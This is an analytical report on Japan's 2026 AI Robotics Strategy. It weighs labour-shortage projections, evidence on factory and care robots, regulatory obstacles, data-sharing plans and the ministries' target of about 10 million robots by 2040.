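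The argument for both is that Japan has data that is not on the public internet. Developers everywhere can train on what is online, and those with the most computing power gain the most from it, but much of what workers know about welding a hull or lifting a patient is not there. Akazawa, the industry minister, said Japan has data that others lack in elderly care, disaster response, factories and the dismantling of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Asia Times reported that Noetra does not aim to compete with OpenAI and other makers of advanced general-purpose models.

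This is a reasonable strategy, but Japan has less of an advantage than Akazawa's list suggests. Experienced workers do not automatically give Japan the data to train a robot model, which needs recordings of what a machine sensed and how it moved. METI described physical data as overwhelmingly scarce in its November 2025 slides. Factories hold other records, but METI is funding research into how to prepare them for AI (*Selection of Nine R&D Themes related to Making Manufacturing and Other Data*, 2026).

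METI is addressing the shortage of robot data by having companies pool theirs. American and Chinese developers mostly collect robot data for their own use. In Japan, the AI Robot Association is building a shared collection, and companies that use its data or models must contribute some of their own data. The collection will grow quickly only if manufacturers share, and many regard data from their shop floors as a trade secret.

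## Japan's labour shortage and the evidence on robots

The government wants AI robots mainly because Japan is running short of workers. In its AI Robotics Strategy, the Cabinet Secretariat calls the shortage structural and says it already limits what businesses can do. The Secretariat also sees a commercial opening, because countries with too few workers will probably be the first to buy robots in large numbers.

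### A smaller working-age population

Japan had 73.29 million people aged 15 to 64 on 1 March 2026, according to the Statistics Bureau's *人口推計* (2026). The number peaked at about 87.3 million in 1995 and has since fallen by 16%. In 2023, the government's National Institute of Population and Social Security Research projected that it would fall to about 62.1 million by 2040.

To reach that figure, the working-age population would have to shrink by about 760,000 a year on average. In the year to March 2026 it shrank by only 265,000. The decline should speed up in the later 2030s, when people born in the early-1970s baby boom turn 65.

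The number of people working hasn't fallen yet. It was about 68.5 million in July 2026, with unemployment at 2.4%, according to the Statistics Bureau's labour force survey, *労働力調査（基本集計）* (2026). More women and older people have taken jobs, and the number of people neither working nor looking for work had fallen for 53 months in a row.

In 2019, a labour ministry study group projected that Japan's workforce would shrink by 20% between 2017 and 2040 if the economy did not grow and women and older people still had trouble finding jobs (The Japan Times, 2019). METI now expects a smaller fall of about 6% between 2022 and 2040.

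### Eleven million missing workers, or almost none

The best-known estimate of the future shortage is 11 million workers in 2040, about as many as the whole workforce of the region around Osaka and Kyoto. It comes from *Future Predictions 2040 in Japan* by Recruit Works Institute, which belongs to the large recruitment company Recruit. The institute estimated how many workers each industry would want, given its output, wages and working hours, and how many people of each age and sex would be willing to work. It expected the supply of workers to drop from 65.9 million in 2022 to 57.7 million in 2040, while demand stayed at around 68 million.

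*人的資本経営に求められる労働需給将来推計*, by 松岡 and 早川 (2026) of the consultancy Nomura Research Institute, also puts the shortage at about 11 million. But METI's slides from June, *2040年の就業構造推計（改訂版）と人材需給ミスマッチを踏まえた取組について* (2026), show no large overall shortage.

| | Recruit Works Institute | METI |
|---|---|---|
| Workers available in 2040 | 57.7 million | 63.0 million |
| Overall shortage | 11.0 million | None of any size |
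| Economic growth | Little | 1.7% a year after inflation |
| Population projection | 2017 | 2023 |
| AI and robots | Not modelled separately | With better skills, worth about 2 million workers |

Nearly half of the difference comes from the supply of workers. The older population projection put the working-age population at 71.7 million in 2025, but the actual number was still 1.6 million higher in March 2026. For 2040, the newer projection is 2.3 million higher than the older one, partly because it assumes more immigration. The 11 million figure is therefore probably too high, even without counting robots.

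METI's figure has the opposite problem. It already assumes that robots will help to close the gap, so it can't be used as evidence that they will close it. The projection assumes that companies will raise their investment in Japan by 4% a year, to 200 trillion yen in fiscal 2040, and spend much more of it on software, research and robots. Without an active industrial policy, METI expects growth of just 0.1% a year. Before comparing demand for workers with supply, METI also subtracts the 2 million workers' worth of labour that it expects AI, robots and better skills to save.

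Recruit Works based its shortage figure of 11 million on the number of people employers would want to hire. A shortage of that size would not mean 11 million empty posts, because some employers would raise pay, some would offer less service, and others would close.

### Which jobs are short of people

The two projections differ even more for particular kinds of work. Except in the last row, METI's figures in this table are for "field workers", such as machine operators, builders and service staff.

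| Work | Recruit Works Institute, 2040 | METI, 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | 998,000 short | 260,000 surplus |
| Construction | 657,000 short | 310,000 short |
| Manufacturing | 1.12 million short | 2.56 million short |
| Hotels, restaurants and other customer service | 566,000 short | 120,000 surplus |
| Office work | 1.57 million short, including technicians and specialists | 4.37 million surplus, clerical staff only |

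The categories don't match exactly, but the disagreement over transport is too large to be explained by definitions alone. METI allowed for automation, while Recruit Works kept the mix of occupations within each industry as it was in 2020. In the Recruit Works model, a haulage company therefore needs as many drivers per unit of business in 2040 as it did in 2020.

Plenty of evidence shows that Japan is already short of workers. In ministry papers submitted to the Cabinet Secretariat, the police agency reported about 6.7 vacancies for every applicant for security work, compared with about 1.1 for all jobs. About 47% of guards are 60 or older, and a fifth are at least 70. The transport and industry ministries warned that haulage capacity could fall 34.1% short of demand by 2030, because a 2024 limit on drivers' overtime made an existing shortage worse. The number of people whose main work is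 farming may drop from 1.16 million to 300,000 in twenty years.

Care homes and home-care services had about 2.15 million care workers in fiscal 2022 and will need 2.72 million in 2040, according to estimates by the prefectures. The sector therefore has to add 570,000 workers. Recruit Works' similar figure of 580,000 is a shortage, meaning the number of care workers the sector will fail to find.

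METI expects AI to save the most labour in office work, so most of the savings would come from software. It estimates that employers would need 15.3 million office workers in 2040 without generative AI, 10.4 million in its main projection, and 6.8 million if AI advances faster. For workers who carry and load goods, the estimates are 2.4 million, 2.0 million and 1.3 million.

The government wants robots because workers are scarce, but companies would also need far more engineers and IT specialists to put AI and robots to use. METI expects a shortage of 3.4 million of these workers, compared with 2.6 million field workers.

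Location makes this harder. METI projects a surplus of 1.93 million workers in Tokyo and its three neighbouring prefectures, mostly in offices, and shortages in the north and the rest of the Kanto region. These figures are largely based on past trends in who takes which job continuing, with young people still choosing office careers. If changes in pay or schooling lead more of them to choose other work, the gaps will be smaller.

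### What factory robots did to employment

METI took its estimates of AI's effects from work at the Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry, a government body. Kyoji Fukao's *AI・ロボット技術の進展と2040年産業構造の推計* (2025) describes a model that covers these effects by industry and occupation. For the part on automation, Fukao, Matsuo and Yoshino adapted the economist Daron Acemoglu's theories and allowed for AI and robots becoming cheaper, in *AI and Robotics Technology and Changes in Production Structure*. Their results depend on assumptions about technology that does not exist yet, so studies of robots already in use are a useful check on them.

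The main study of Japanese factories is *Robots and Employment* (2024), by Daisuke Adachi, Daiji Kawaguchi and Yukiko Saito. It uses records of robot shipments from 1978 to 2017, broken down by the buyer's industry and the robot's task. A growing industry buys more robots and also hires more people, so simply comparing industries with many and few robots would be misleading. The economists therefore used changes in robot prices. When welding robots became cheaper relative to assembly robots, for example, carmakers benefited more than electronics firms because they do more welding. The price change did not depend on how many people any one carmaker wanted to hire.

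In Japan, lower robot prices led firms to use more robots and employ more people. One additional robot per 1,000 workers raised local employment by about 2.2%. In the United States, Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo had found that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points. The results probably differ because robots lowered Japanese manufacturers' costs and helped them sell more, including abroad, so they needed more people for the work robots couldn't do.

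This is reassuring for anyone who fears that robots will cause unemployment, but it complicates the government's argument, because if robots lead companies to hire more people, they do not free workers for other industries. Robots may still be worth having, since the country produces more with the workers it has. But care homes may not hire more people when they adopt robots, because they can't export their services. The robots in the study also repeated fixed movements in factories, unlike the ones the government wants now.

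### Robots in nursing homes

Japan is one of the few countries where economists can study robots in care. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021), by Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka, analyses a 2017 survey of 860 nursing homes. Homes that buy robots may be better managed or shorter of staff than others. To allow for this, the researchers used differences in how generously prefectures subsidised care robots, since larger subsidies gave homes a reason to buy robots that had little to do with their staffing.

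Care homes with robots had more care workers and nurses, mainly on part-time and other flexible contracts, and less difficulty keeping staff. Regular nurses earned somewhat less per month, perhaps because they worked fewer night shifts or had lighter duties. Robots may not explain all of these differences, since a prefecture that subsidises robots may also help care homes in other ways.

*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2025), a later study by the same researchers, followed homes over time. Employment and retention again rose with robot use, and the link was strongest for monitoring devices. Staff spent more of their time on work that needs human contact, and homes used fewer physical restraints. The study is stronger evidence that these changes accompanied robot use than that robots caused them.

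Better retention is a benefit in a sector that needs 570,000 more people. But neither study shows that a home can look after the same residents with fewer staff, and the labour-shortage argument depends on that. This is partly because the law generally requires nursing homes to have at least one care worker or nurse for every three residents, so they can't cut staff much even if a machine saves time. Since 2024, the health ministry has let some private homes that use technology well have 10% fewer staff than this minimum.

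Much of this equipment is also a robot only in a loose sense. A monitoring device, for example, is often a sensor under a mattress that alerts staff when a resident gets up. Adoption is lowest for some of the heaviest physical work. According to the health ministry's figures in the Cabinet Secretariat papers, 30% of care providers had monitoring or communication devices, 9.7% had machines to help lift people, and 0.5% had devices to help with using the toilet.

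### "Robots Won't Save Japan"

The anthropologist James Wright reached a more negative conclusion in *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023). He spent time with care-robot developers at AIST, the institute that now runs half of the model project, and then watched staff at a nursing home near Tokyo try three machines.

One was Hug, a lifting machine that helps a person move from a bed to a wheelchair. Staff stopped using it after a few days because they had to wheel it from room to room, which took time away from residents. Another was Paro, a robot seal that responds to stroking. Some residents liked it, but staff had to watch over it because one resident became very attached to it and another tried to pull off its fur. The third, a small humanoid called Pepper, led exercise sessions. Residents followed it only when a care worker stood beside it and copied its movements.

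In each case the robot created new tasks for staff, who had to fetch it, set it up, clean it, explain it, monitor it and put it away. Wright also worried that care workers would lose the part of the job they valued most and end up tending the robots, which could make care work less skilled and worse paid.

This detailed study covers only a few machines in one home, so it can't show how common the problem is. It also contradicts the surveys less than it seems to, because sensors stay under the mattress and need little attention, while a lifting machine needs someone to push it.

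Supporters of physical AI reply that Wright observed older technology. The Cabinet Secretariat argues in the robot strategy that robots that learn from data will take less time to set up and cope better with changing surroundings. It also concedes that safety, reliability, long tasks and responsibility for accidents remain unsolved problems.

The reply is most convincing for conversation. Pepper had a limited set of responses, and language models now talk far more naturally. That should help with recreation and with keeping records, which takes up a lot of care workers' time. But residents won't necessarily exercise because a robot asks them to.

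There is less evidence on fetching and storing. A robot that drives itself to the right room would remove the main complaint about Hug. Service robots could already navigate a building when Mori assessed them in 2020.

The evidence is weakest for robots that touch and lift people. In February 2025, Reuters reported that AIREC, a 150-kilogram humanoid from Waseda University, had rolled a man onto his side, the movement needed to change a nappy. Its lead developer expected it to be ready for care homes around 2030 and to cost at least 10 million yen. The demonstration was on a healthy adult, so it provides little evidence of how the robot would handle a frail person who is frightened or moves suddenly.

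Managers in the industry were sceptical too. For Recruit Works Institute's *進む機械化・自動化 変わる働き方*, researchers interviewed about 50 companies in 2023. The companies expected a good deal of automation in factories, transport and offices, but little in medicine, care and construction. The institute concluded that helping people eat, wash and use the toilet would never be fully automated. That may be too strong, since it predates the recent advances in robot models, but METI's much newer projection is also cautious. In it, AI and robots reduce the need for health-care assistants and similar workers in 2040 by just 1 to 2%, or by about 16% if the technology advances faster.

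### Immigration, later retirement, pay and software

Foreign workers are already slowing the decline more than robots are. Between the 2020 and 2025 censuses, the number of Japanese citizens fell by 4.27 million and the number of foreign residents rose by 1.09 million to a record 3.84 million, according to nippon.com's *Japan Census Highlights Accelerating Population Decline* (2026). Immigration therefore offset about a quarter of the loss.

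Japan opened a visa for "specified skilled workers" in April 2019, at first in 14 fields, including construction and nursing care. In April 2027, a new training scheme will replace the technical intern programme, which critics had long attacked for tying workers to one employer. In January 2026, the cabinet set a joint ceiling of about 1.23 million people for the visa and the new scheme by March 2029. Prime Minister Takaichi's government has promised stricter immigration control in general but still plans to bring in workers for these fields.

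METI's forecast supply of workers already includes foreigners, so immigration would reduce the forecast shortage only if more people arrived than the projection assumed. That could well happen, since the foreign population grew by 257,000 in the year to March 2026, while the 2023 projection assumed net arrivals of about 164,000 a year. But Japan must compete for these workers with South Korea, Taiwan and others, and a weak yen makes its wages less attractive.

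Later retirement has also helped a great deal. FNNプライムオンライン's *65歳以上の人口29.6％で過去最高* (2026) reported in September that a record 9.43 million people aged 65 and over had jobs, 26% of the age group, and that the number had risen for 22 years in a row. If the share rose by another five percentage points, Japan would gain about 1.8 million workers, nearly as many as METI expects from AI, robots and better skills together. Raising the share will get harder, though, because the elderly population is ageing. The number of people aged 75 and over grew by 479,000 in a year, while the total aged 65 and over hardly changed. Few people in their late seventies can lift patients or work on scaffolding, so machines that make these jobs lighter may be most useful in helping older staff to stay.

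Higher pay would not bring many more people into work in Japan, since 80.5% of people aged 15 to 64 already have jobs, but it could move workers to where they are needed. By METI's figures, three in five of the surplus office workers would be enough to cover the entire shortage of field workers, if they had the skills and lived in the right places. Care homes can't easily raise wages by themselves because the government sets the fees for most of their services, so raising care workers' pay is largely a decision about taxes and insurance premiums.

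Employers can automate and also raise pay. In an example from Recruit Works Institute, better equipment lets eight people do the work of ten, so the employer could in theory pay each of the eight 25% more, minus the cost of the equipment. Health and welfare services need automation most but have made the least progress. The amount of labour in the sector rose by 36% between 2007 and 2021 with no gain in productivity.

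Ordinary software and simpler procedures could do a lot to ease the shortage. The health ministry wants the share of disability services using digital tools to rise from 32.3% to 90% by 2029, and it has standardised the forms these services submit to local governments. Many shops have reduced till work by letting customers pay at a machine. In a summary of its proposals, Recruit Works Institute combined automation with cutting unnecessary work, small jobs for older people, and useful activities outside people's main jobs, such as helping neighbours. It estimated that the four together could delay the start of the shortage until 2032, which would give Japan about ten years from the time of writing to find a better solution.

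## March 2026: the AI Robotics Strategy

METI worked out most of the reasoning behind the AI Robotics Strategy in 2025. That August it asked ten experts to help plan a new robot policy, and after four meetings it published an outline on 8 October, according to its January 2026 slides. Kensuke Harada, a robotics professor at Osaka University, chaired the group. Several members came from companies that make robots or their parts, including Yaskawa Electric, Kawasaki Heavy Industries, Denso and the start-up Telexistence. No member came from a care home, a shop or a building firm, though ministries that oversee such workplaces sent observers.

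In January 2026 METI set up a second panel, partly to hear from experts on the fields that would use the robots. The panel had until the end of March to draft the strategy and a "roadmap" for each field, which the ministries' liaison conference would then decide on. METI was also the conference's secretariat under the agreement of 16 January, so it was involved in both the draft and the decision. The ministries held working-level meetings on 29 January, 24 February and 17 March, totalling three hours and twenty minutes. The conference adopted the strategy at a half-hour meeting on 26 March.

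The October outline had also covered self-driving cars and drones, which the ministries left out in March. Their main addition was the roadmaps for 16 fields. The Cabinet Secretariat conceded that it had put these together quickly and promised to revise them that spring. The May revision introduced the target of 10 million robots.

### A way out of the deadlock

The strategy is meant to break the deadlock that held back the earlier plans, in which robot makers waited for buyers, who were waiting for lower prices. In January METI judged that Japanese demand for multi-purpose robots was still too small to justify the risk of developing and producing them. American and Chinese companies were investing heavily anyway, with private funding and encouragement from their governments.

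Under its earlier plans, the Japanese government paid for development and trials first and then encouraged companies to buy. Now it wants to support makers and buyers at the same time, so that each has some reason to expect the other to take part.

The government also hopes that data from early AI robots will help improve other robots. An AI robot in a warehouse can record what it saw, how it moved and whether the box arrived intact. Developers can use these recordings to train a better model for every robot that runs it, whereas a conventional robot's success in one warehouse does nothing to improve a robot in another. The Cabinet Secretariat describes a loop in which companies put robots to work early and developers use the resulting data to improve the models. Better models make the robots more capable and cheaper to use, so more companies buy them and the supply of data grows.

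This is the best idea in the strategy because a trial would produce some data even if the customer didn't buy the robot. Under the earlier plans, such a trial had little lasting value.

### A picking robot's way round the loop

Case picking means taking whole boxes from a shelf or conveyor to fill an order. In the strategy's annex, the Cabinet Secretariat lists it among the tasks that companies have begun to automate, and considers wider automation possible within a year or two.

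AI robots can so far do only simple jobs and are still too slow and imprecise, so an early buyer, such as a warehouse company buying picking robots, will probably pay the highest price for the worst version. The government therefore chose early tasks that are worth automating even with a slow robot. Case picking is a doubtful example, since the annex also mentions robots failing to catch boxes on fast conveyors.

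The company has other reasons to hesitate, since the number of boxes rises and falls during the year and a client that reorganises its deliveries could leave the robots idle. Many warehouse and haulage firms are also too small to spread the cost. But they badly need help. In 2025, 52 logistics companies went bankrupt because they could not find enough workers.

If the company buys the robots, they begin to record video, gripping force and operating logs. Before developers can use this data, someone has to label it, synchronize the camera with the arm, remove noise and personal details, and settle who owns the rights. Different warehouses also have to describe their shelves and products in the same way. This work takes time, and much of the benefit goes to other companies, some of them competitors. The most useful recordings may be of dropped and crushed boxes, which the company least wants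 to share.

A developer then trains a new version of the model and tests it, first in simulation and then on real machines. The loop can stall here too, because a model that works well in simulation often does worse on a real robot, and one trained on data from five warehouses may fail in a sixth. The ministries hope that robots will be able to pick single items of a few kinds by 2030, and of many kinds only after that.

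Better models could greatly reduce the cost of setting up a robot. METI's January slides cite a view that teaching a robot a task now takes minutes instead of weeks. If that proves true in ordinary warehouses, it will help most where products change often.

But software doesn't make a motor or a gearbox cheaper. METI's examples of falling prices come mainly from the car industry. Mass production for electric and self-driving cars cut the price of some sensors by about half in four years, and the average price of lithium-ion cells fell by 97% between the 1990s and 2018. Robot makers everywhere can buy these parts. Unitree, a Chinese company, sells a humanoid for $5,900, or about 900,000 yen. If the warehouse company buys its next five robots from China, the loop may continue, but a Chinese maker will get much of the benefit. Japanese security firms already face this choice, and according to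 the annex they are under pressure to buy more expensive domestic robots for economic security.

The last step is to use the robot's skills elsewhere. The ministries chose eight tasks that many fields share, such as indoor carrying, cleaning and handling goods. A robot that can pick boxes in a warehouse is close to being able to put drinks on a supermarket shelf, and with some more development it could fetch military supplies or feed parts to a machine. This gives the loop a better chance than in warehouses alone, because one maker could sell much the same robot to several industries.

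The first purchase and the sharing of data look like the weakest of these steps, because each requires a company to give something up so that others can have better robots later. The government directs much of its support at these two steps.

### Help for makers

The government wants new Japanese makers of multi-purpose robots, preferably start-ups that can draw on suppliers to the car and industrial-robot industries. It plans to support them from research to mass production and maintenance. It will favour makers that work with a "teaching customer", a buyer who helps to develop the robot and then puts it into full use.

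A lack of funding is a large part of the problem. According to METI's slides, the best-funded Japanese robot start-ups had each raised tens of billions of yen, while some American and Chinese ones had raised hundreds of billions. Mujin, which makes warehouse robots, raised 36.4 billion yen in December 2025. Three months earlier, Figure AI, an American maker of humanoid robots, had raised more than 150 billion. The strategy includes a promise of better funding at every stage of a start-up's growth, but it does not set an amount.

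The government plans to strengthen the design and production of robot motors, speed reducers and sensors. Its one-page list of measures includes support for factories that mass-produce these parts or whole robots. Companies would also get cheap access to the expensive software and ready-made circuit designs needed to develop test chips. Robots need onboard chips because they have to make many decisions without waiting for a distant data centre.

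The government also wants more Japanese makers to use standard parts and connections, so that one company can design a robot, another can build it and a third can write the program for a particular job. Workers could adjust simple tasks themselves, for example by telling the robot what to do in ordinary Japanese. System integrators would still handle work that needs careful safety design, and the government hopes AI companies will move into this business too.

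### Keeping data both shared and safe

Companies would share data through what the Cabinet Secretariat calls "data spaces". The data would stay with the companies that collected it, and others could use it under agreed permissions, with a record of who used what. This could suit a warehouse company that would let a robot maker study its failed grips but doesn't want a competitor to see how much it ships.

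The government also intends to protect robot data from leaks through measures such as closed networks and limits on where companies can store or move it. These should make companies more willing to take part, but they will slow the loop if every new use of the data needs new permissions.

### The state as a reliable customer

The government plans to reduce the risk that large buyers, such as supermarket chains, take when they promise to buy robots every year, since the robots may disappoint or the maker may close. The strategy does not specify how. The government could share losses, guarantee repairs or help pay for replacements, and each would cost the state a different amount.

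Most existing subsidies help companies buy robots, but security companies usually rent them for a monthly fee that includes maintenance. In the May annex, the ministries promised to consider support for rental services.

The government would also be a customer. Officials call this "anchor tenancy", after the large shop that draws smaller ones to a shopping centre. In March they named disaster response, construction and defence as the main areas, and in the May revision the Cabinet Secretariat added research.

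Fire services would test robots and deploy those that prove safe and effective. In construction, on-site trials would help officials decide whether to revise design and building standards. The defence ministry would greatly expand research, have the Self-Defense Forces try out robots, and consider larger purchases. None of this is yet a firm order that a robot maker could borrow against, since neither the main text nor the list of measures includes the number of robots the state will buy.

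The benefit of public purchasing to the rest of the market is also uncertain. A robot that crosses rubble needs legs or tracks and protection from heat and dust, which a shop has no reason to pay for. Defence purchases may be more useful, because several of the planned tasks are warehouse work, such as loading, storing and fetching supplies, but the military may not be able to share the data.

### The Center of Excellence

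The government plans a national centre, called the Center of Excellence, where robot makers, AI developers, integrators and large customers would work together. It would have a physical part with mock-ups of real workplaces and a digital part with computing power, data and simulations. In May, officials specified that the mock-ups should reproduce factories, warehouses and harsh settings such as disaster sites and nuclear plants being decommissioned.

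Such a centre would let the warehouse company test robots at low cost. A developer could set up an aisle of untidy shelves, run the robot overnight to see when it drops boxes, and correct the model before it reached a customer. Small companies could share the equipment and learn how to operate the robots. The centre would also evaluate safety, help write standards and host student competitions.

The Cabinet Office similarly argued in a paper for the liaison conference that Japan has good manufacturing and control technology but no neutral place where companies and universities can test AI together with physical machines. Its model was IMEC, a Belgian research centre where competing chip companies share facilities. Neutrality matters because a robot maker is unlikely to show an unfinished product in a rival's laboratory.

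A mock-up can only include the problems its builders anticipate, though, and a real warehouse will always have others.

### What had money by December 2026

The AI part of the strategy received money first. METI had awarded funding to Noetra and AIST for the domestic model, and NEDO was funding AIRoA's work on robot data and a robot foundation model under a project running from fiscal 2025 to 2029. GENIAC had opened a category for robot models, and its funding can help pay for robots and staff as well as computing.

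The government was also building the regional support network for small manufacturers that METI had planned before the strategy.

Much of the rest depends on the budget for fiscal 2027, which begins in April 2027. The May strategy and the list of measures give no site, budget or opening date for the Center of Excellence. So the state had paid for better models and more data before it had done much to secure buyers, although the strategy's purpose was to do both at once.

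### The 80-watt rule

Japan's workplace safety rules could prevent the use of a picking robot even if it worked well. An employer must put a fence or other barrier around an industrial robot that could endanger workers, unless its rated output is 80 watts or less. Lifting a 20-kilogram box one metre in one second takes about 200 watts, not counting the weight of the arm, so a robot that moves heavy boxes at a useful speed will usually exceed the limit.

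A fence makes sense for a robot bolted to a factory floor, but not for one meant to move around among people. The rule applies only where workers could be in danger, so not every powerful robot needs a fence. But the danger is harder to judge for an AI robot, because it works out its movements as it goes, while a conventional arm follows a fixed path that an engineer can check in advance.

The ministries list this rule as an obstacle in most of the fields (at least 12), from shipbuilding to hotels. An expert committee on self-operating and remotely operated machines is considering what safety duties, skills and technology each kind of work should require. The government will then decide what to require for particular machines, including AI robots, but the annex has no date for this decision.

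### Fire rules in a warehouse

The picking robots would normally drive to their chargers by themselves, often at night. Their lithium-ion batteries can catch fire, so the company has to comply with the Fire Service Act and local fire-prevention rules. It is unclear how these apply to several robots charging unattended. If someone had to watch them, the company would save less labour than it hoped. The government plans to collect actual cases and then clarify how the rules apply.

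Large warehouses also have fire-resistant walls and shutters that divide them into fire compartments, so that a fire can't spread through the whole building. A robot that carries boxes between compartments has to pass through an opening in a wall. If it stops there when the fire alarm sounds, it may keep the shutter from closing.

The ministries want a standard design for automatic carriers and a way to test it. When a detector goes off, the carriers would have to stay clear of the space where the shutters come down, and conveyors would stop as the shutters close. This will probably be easier to settle than the 80-watt rule, since engineers can test whether a doorway is clear.

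### Who pays for a mistake

If a hotel robot breaks a guest's suitcase, the guest may not know whether to complain to the hotel, the robot's maker or the company that maintains it. The ministries give this example in the annex and list the same uncertainty for care home robots that bump into residents.

The problem is harder in shipyards, where a robot that inspects welds may pass a bad one and the defect may come to light only years later. The yard, the integrator and the maker would each have reason to blame one of the others, or the training data. The ministries want a way to keep records of the AI's decisions and sensor readings so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. They also want to clarify each company's responsibility.

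Records would help establish the facts, but they don't determine who should pay. METI was already leading the government's work on that question under the AI Basic Plan. Until that is settled, a cautious company may not want to be the first to use a robot near the public.

### Cameras in private places

Robots need cameras to find their way, and in a hotel these cameras may record guests' faces or the inside of their rooms. Inspection robots and drones can film people in the street. The ministries acknowledge that hotels have no rules for handling such images, and promise to decide who is responsible for the data and whom guests should contact after a leak.

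The proposal for care homes is to process sensitive images and health data inside the building. This protects residents, but it conflicts with the loop, which relies on sending data out of the workplace to improve a shared model. Developers could remove names and blur faces first. But a care robot has to learn from how a frail person moves or reacts to being touched, and this data is hard to anonymize without losing the details that make it useful.

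### Robots on the road

Outdoor robots are also subject to traffic law. A patrol robot that uses public roads may count as a "remotely operated small vehicle", in which case a person must supervise it remotely. By May 2026 one operator could watch up to four delivery robots at a time, and companies had tested ten. The need for supervision limits how many guards a security company can replace with robots.

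Security companies also complained about a technical standard for such vehicles. The standard overlaps with the road rules, and a maker may have to be certified again each time it updates the robot. That would be a serious problem for any robot in the government's loop, which depends on frequent updates.

### The regulatory reform council

METI took some of these problems to a working group of the government's regulatory reform council on 30 April 2026, in a paper covering building and security work. Building sites had no clear safety standard for mobile robots, and it was uncertain what rules a four-legged robot should follow when walking along a public road between a site and its office. Limits on radio strength also made it hard for robots to mark out a large floor in one go.

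The paper made a good case for changing at least some rules. About 30 security guards die at work each year, many of them while directing traffic, so keeping robots out has dangers too.

Four weeks later, the revised annex included responses to most of these points. Nearly all were promises to study a rule or clarify how it applies. For security robots, the ministries went a little further and promised to avoid excessive double regulation. Other areas had seen more progress. Safety rules for automated construction machines had existed since March 2025, and in May 2026 parliament was considering a bill to let local governments require less green space around factories, leaving more room for automated production lines.

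### Certifying a robot that keeps changing

The government wants a certification system to show which robots are safe. In March it promised only to consider one, but in May it promised to set one up and link it to subsidies, for example by limiting them to buyers of certified robots. Certification could then become almost compulsory for makers without a new law. For security against hacking, officials may use or extend JC-STAR, an existing Japanese label for internet-connected products.

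A certificate would help the warehouse company, which can't judge a robot's safety by itself. It might also make insurers and managers more comfortable with removing a fence. But a start-up will find it harder to pay for testing than Kawasaki or Yaskawa will.

It is also unclear what the tests should be. In August 2026, a discussion group at an AIST workshop found that there was still no agreed list of hazards for AI that works alongside people in homes, kitchens and care. Existing tests mostly check one task at a time, but a robot can complete a task unsafely or create a new danger, such as sharp pieces on the floor after it drops a plate. The group suggested first deciding in which situations a robot can be safe, and then building it to operate only in those.

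Japan's AI Safety Institute has a supporting role in this work. METI intends to consult it, along with the Japan Robot Association and the successor to the Robot Revolution Initiative, on safety and security. The Cabinet Office also planned to involve the institute in a study of how similar bodies abroad approach physical AI and what test methods and facilities Japan would need. Neither task gives the institute power to approve robots or keep them off the market.

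The government has not decided how certification would handle updates to a robot's AI model. Requiring a full test of every new model would slow improvement and remove much of the loop's value, but if makers could change the model freely, the certificate would soon be out of date. One compromise would be to certify a separate safety system that limits the robot's speed and force regardless of the AI's commands, and to let the maker update the rest. That would work better for a robot carrying boxes than for one lifting a patient, where even a slow, gentle movement can be the wrong one.

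## May 2026: the target of 10 million robots in 18 fields

The AI Robotics Strategy that the ministries adopted in March 2026 had no target for the number of robots. The May revision set a target of about 10 million by 2040. Targets for particular fields of work make up roughly two-thirds of that number, and the ministries have not published figures for the rest.

### From no number to 10 million

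The March annex, also from the Cabinet Secretariat, had one page on each of 15 fields, from shipbuilding to waste disposal, and each page mostly listed problems. Defence, the sixteenth field, had no page. For the May version, the ministries wrote two pages on each of the 16 fields, listed measures for most of the problems, and set a target number of robots for seven fields.

They also added two fields, one for medical care and one for restaurants and food manufacturing. According to the Cabinet Secretariat's minutes of the 27 May meeting, the agriculture ministry said restaurants and food factories were already automating serving and production but still needed machines that could do several jobs. The health ministry wanted robots to carry things around hospitals, assist in surgery and help with drug research. It warned of serious technical and legal obstacles, and planned to proceed in stages.

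When the government announced the target for 18 fields, it had plans for only 16 of them. The ministries postponed the roadmaps for the two new fields, and neither appears to have been published by early December 2026.

The text dated 27 May and the one METI published on 30 June are the same revision, although NHK and the Nikkei reported the target as new on the later date, according to TechNews, a Taiwanese site.

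It is unclear when officials settled on the number. It doesn't appear in the minutes of 27 May or in the Cabinet Secretariat's minutes of a working-level meeting five days earlier, where officials went through the obstacles in each group of fields. These minutes are only summaries, so the number may have come up without anyone recording it. Officials may also have worked it out elsewhere, or after the approval, since the chair still had to settle the final wording.

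### The targets for each field

The robot numbers below come from the Cabinet Secretariat's May annex. The last column is the yearly growth needed to get from the 2030 target to the 2040 target.

| Field | By 2030 | By 2040 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-batch manufacturing | 160,000 | 2,210,000 | 30% |
| Logistics (warehouses and deliveries) | 80,000 | 1,600,000 | 35% |
| Retail | 70,000 | 1,530,000 | 36% |
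| Care | No target | 700,000 | – |
| Civil engineering and building (two fields) | 30,000 | 620,000 | 35% |
| Security | 7,000 | 190,000 | 39% |
| Total | 347,000 | 6,850,000 | 33%, leaving out care |

The total for 2040 is 6.85 million robots, 3.15 million short of the 10 million target. Eleven fields have no figure: shipbuilding, infrastructure maintenance, hotels, farming, forestry, waste disposal, disaster response, policing, defence and the two new fields.

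The strategy's wording, "on the scale of" 10 million, allows for some rounding, but hardly for a gap of three million robots. The two new fields would have to fill most of that gap. If each had a target as large as retail's, the total would reach 9.9 million. Targets that large are conceivable, since restaurants, food factories and hospitals employ many people, but they would leave almost nothing for farms, hotels and the other seven fields. The ministries may have unpublished estimates for all of these, but without them nobody outside the government can check the total.

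Manufacturing, logistics and retail make up 78% of the published targets. Care accounts for about a tenth, and food factories have no target. Some press reports were misleading about where the robots would go. TechRadar's *Japan reveals new Noetra plan to flood the country*, for example, put nursing homes and food factories at the centre of the plan.

The targets don't closely follow METI's projections of where workers will be scarce, either. Logistics has the second-largest target, although METI expects a small surplus of transport workers in 2040. (METI's projection already allows for some automation, so the two are not necessarily in conflict.)

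### Where the figures come from

The Cabinet Secretariat's revised strategy presents the 10 million target as the outcome of drawing up plans for each field. The ministries looked at how feasible robots were and how large demand might be in each field, and METI's expert panel discussed the results. The Cabinet Secretariat's May summary lists the criteria for choosing fields, including market size, the state of the technology and how much harm a robot's mistakes would do.

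The annex shows no working for figures as precise as 2.21 million. It has no estimate of how many workplaces would buy robots, how many each would need or how long a robot would last, so the figures are hard to judge. Wholesale and retail businesses employ about 15% of Japan's workers, or some 10 million people, so the retail target amounts to roughly one robot for every seven of these workers. The care target amounts to about one robot for every four workers that the sector will need in 2040.

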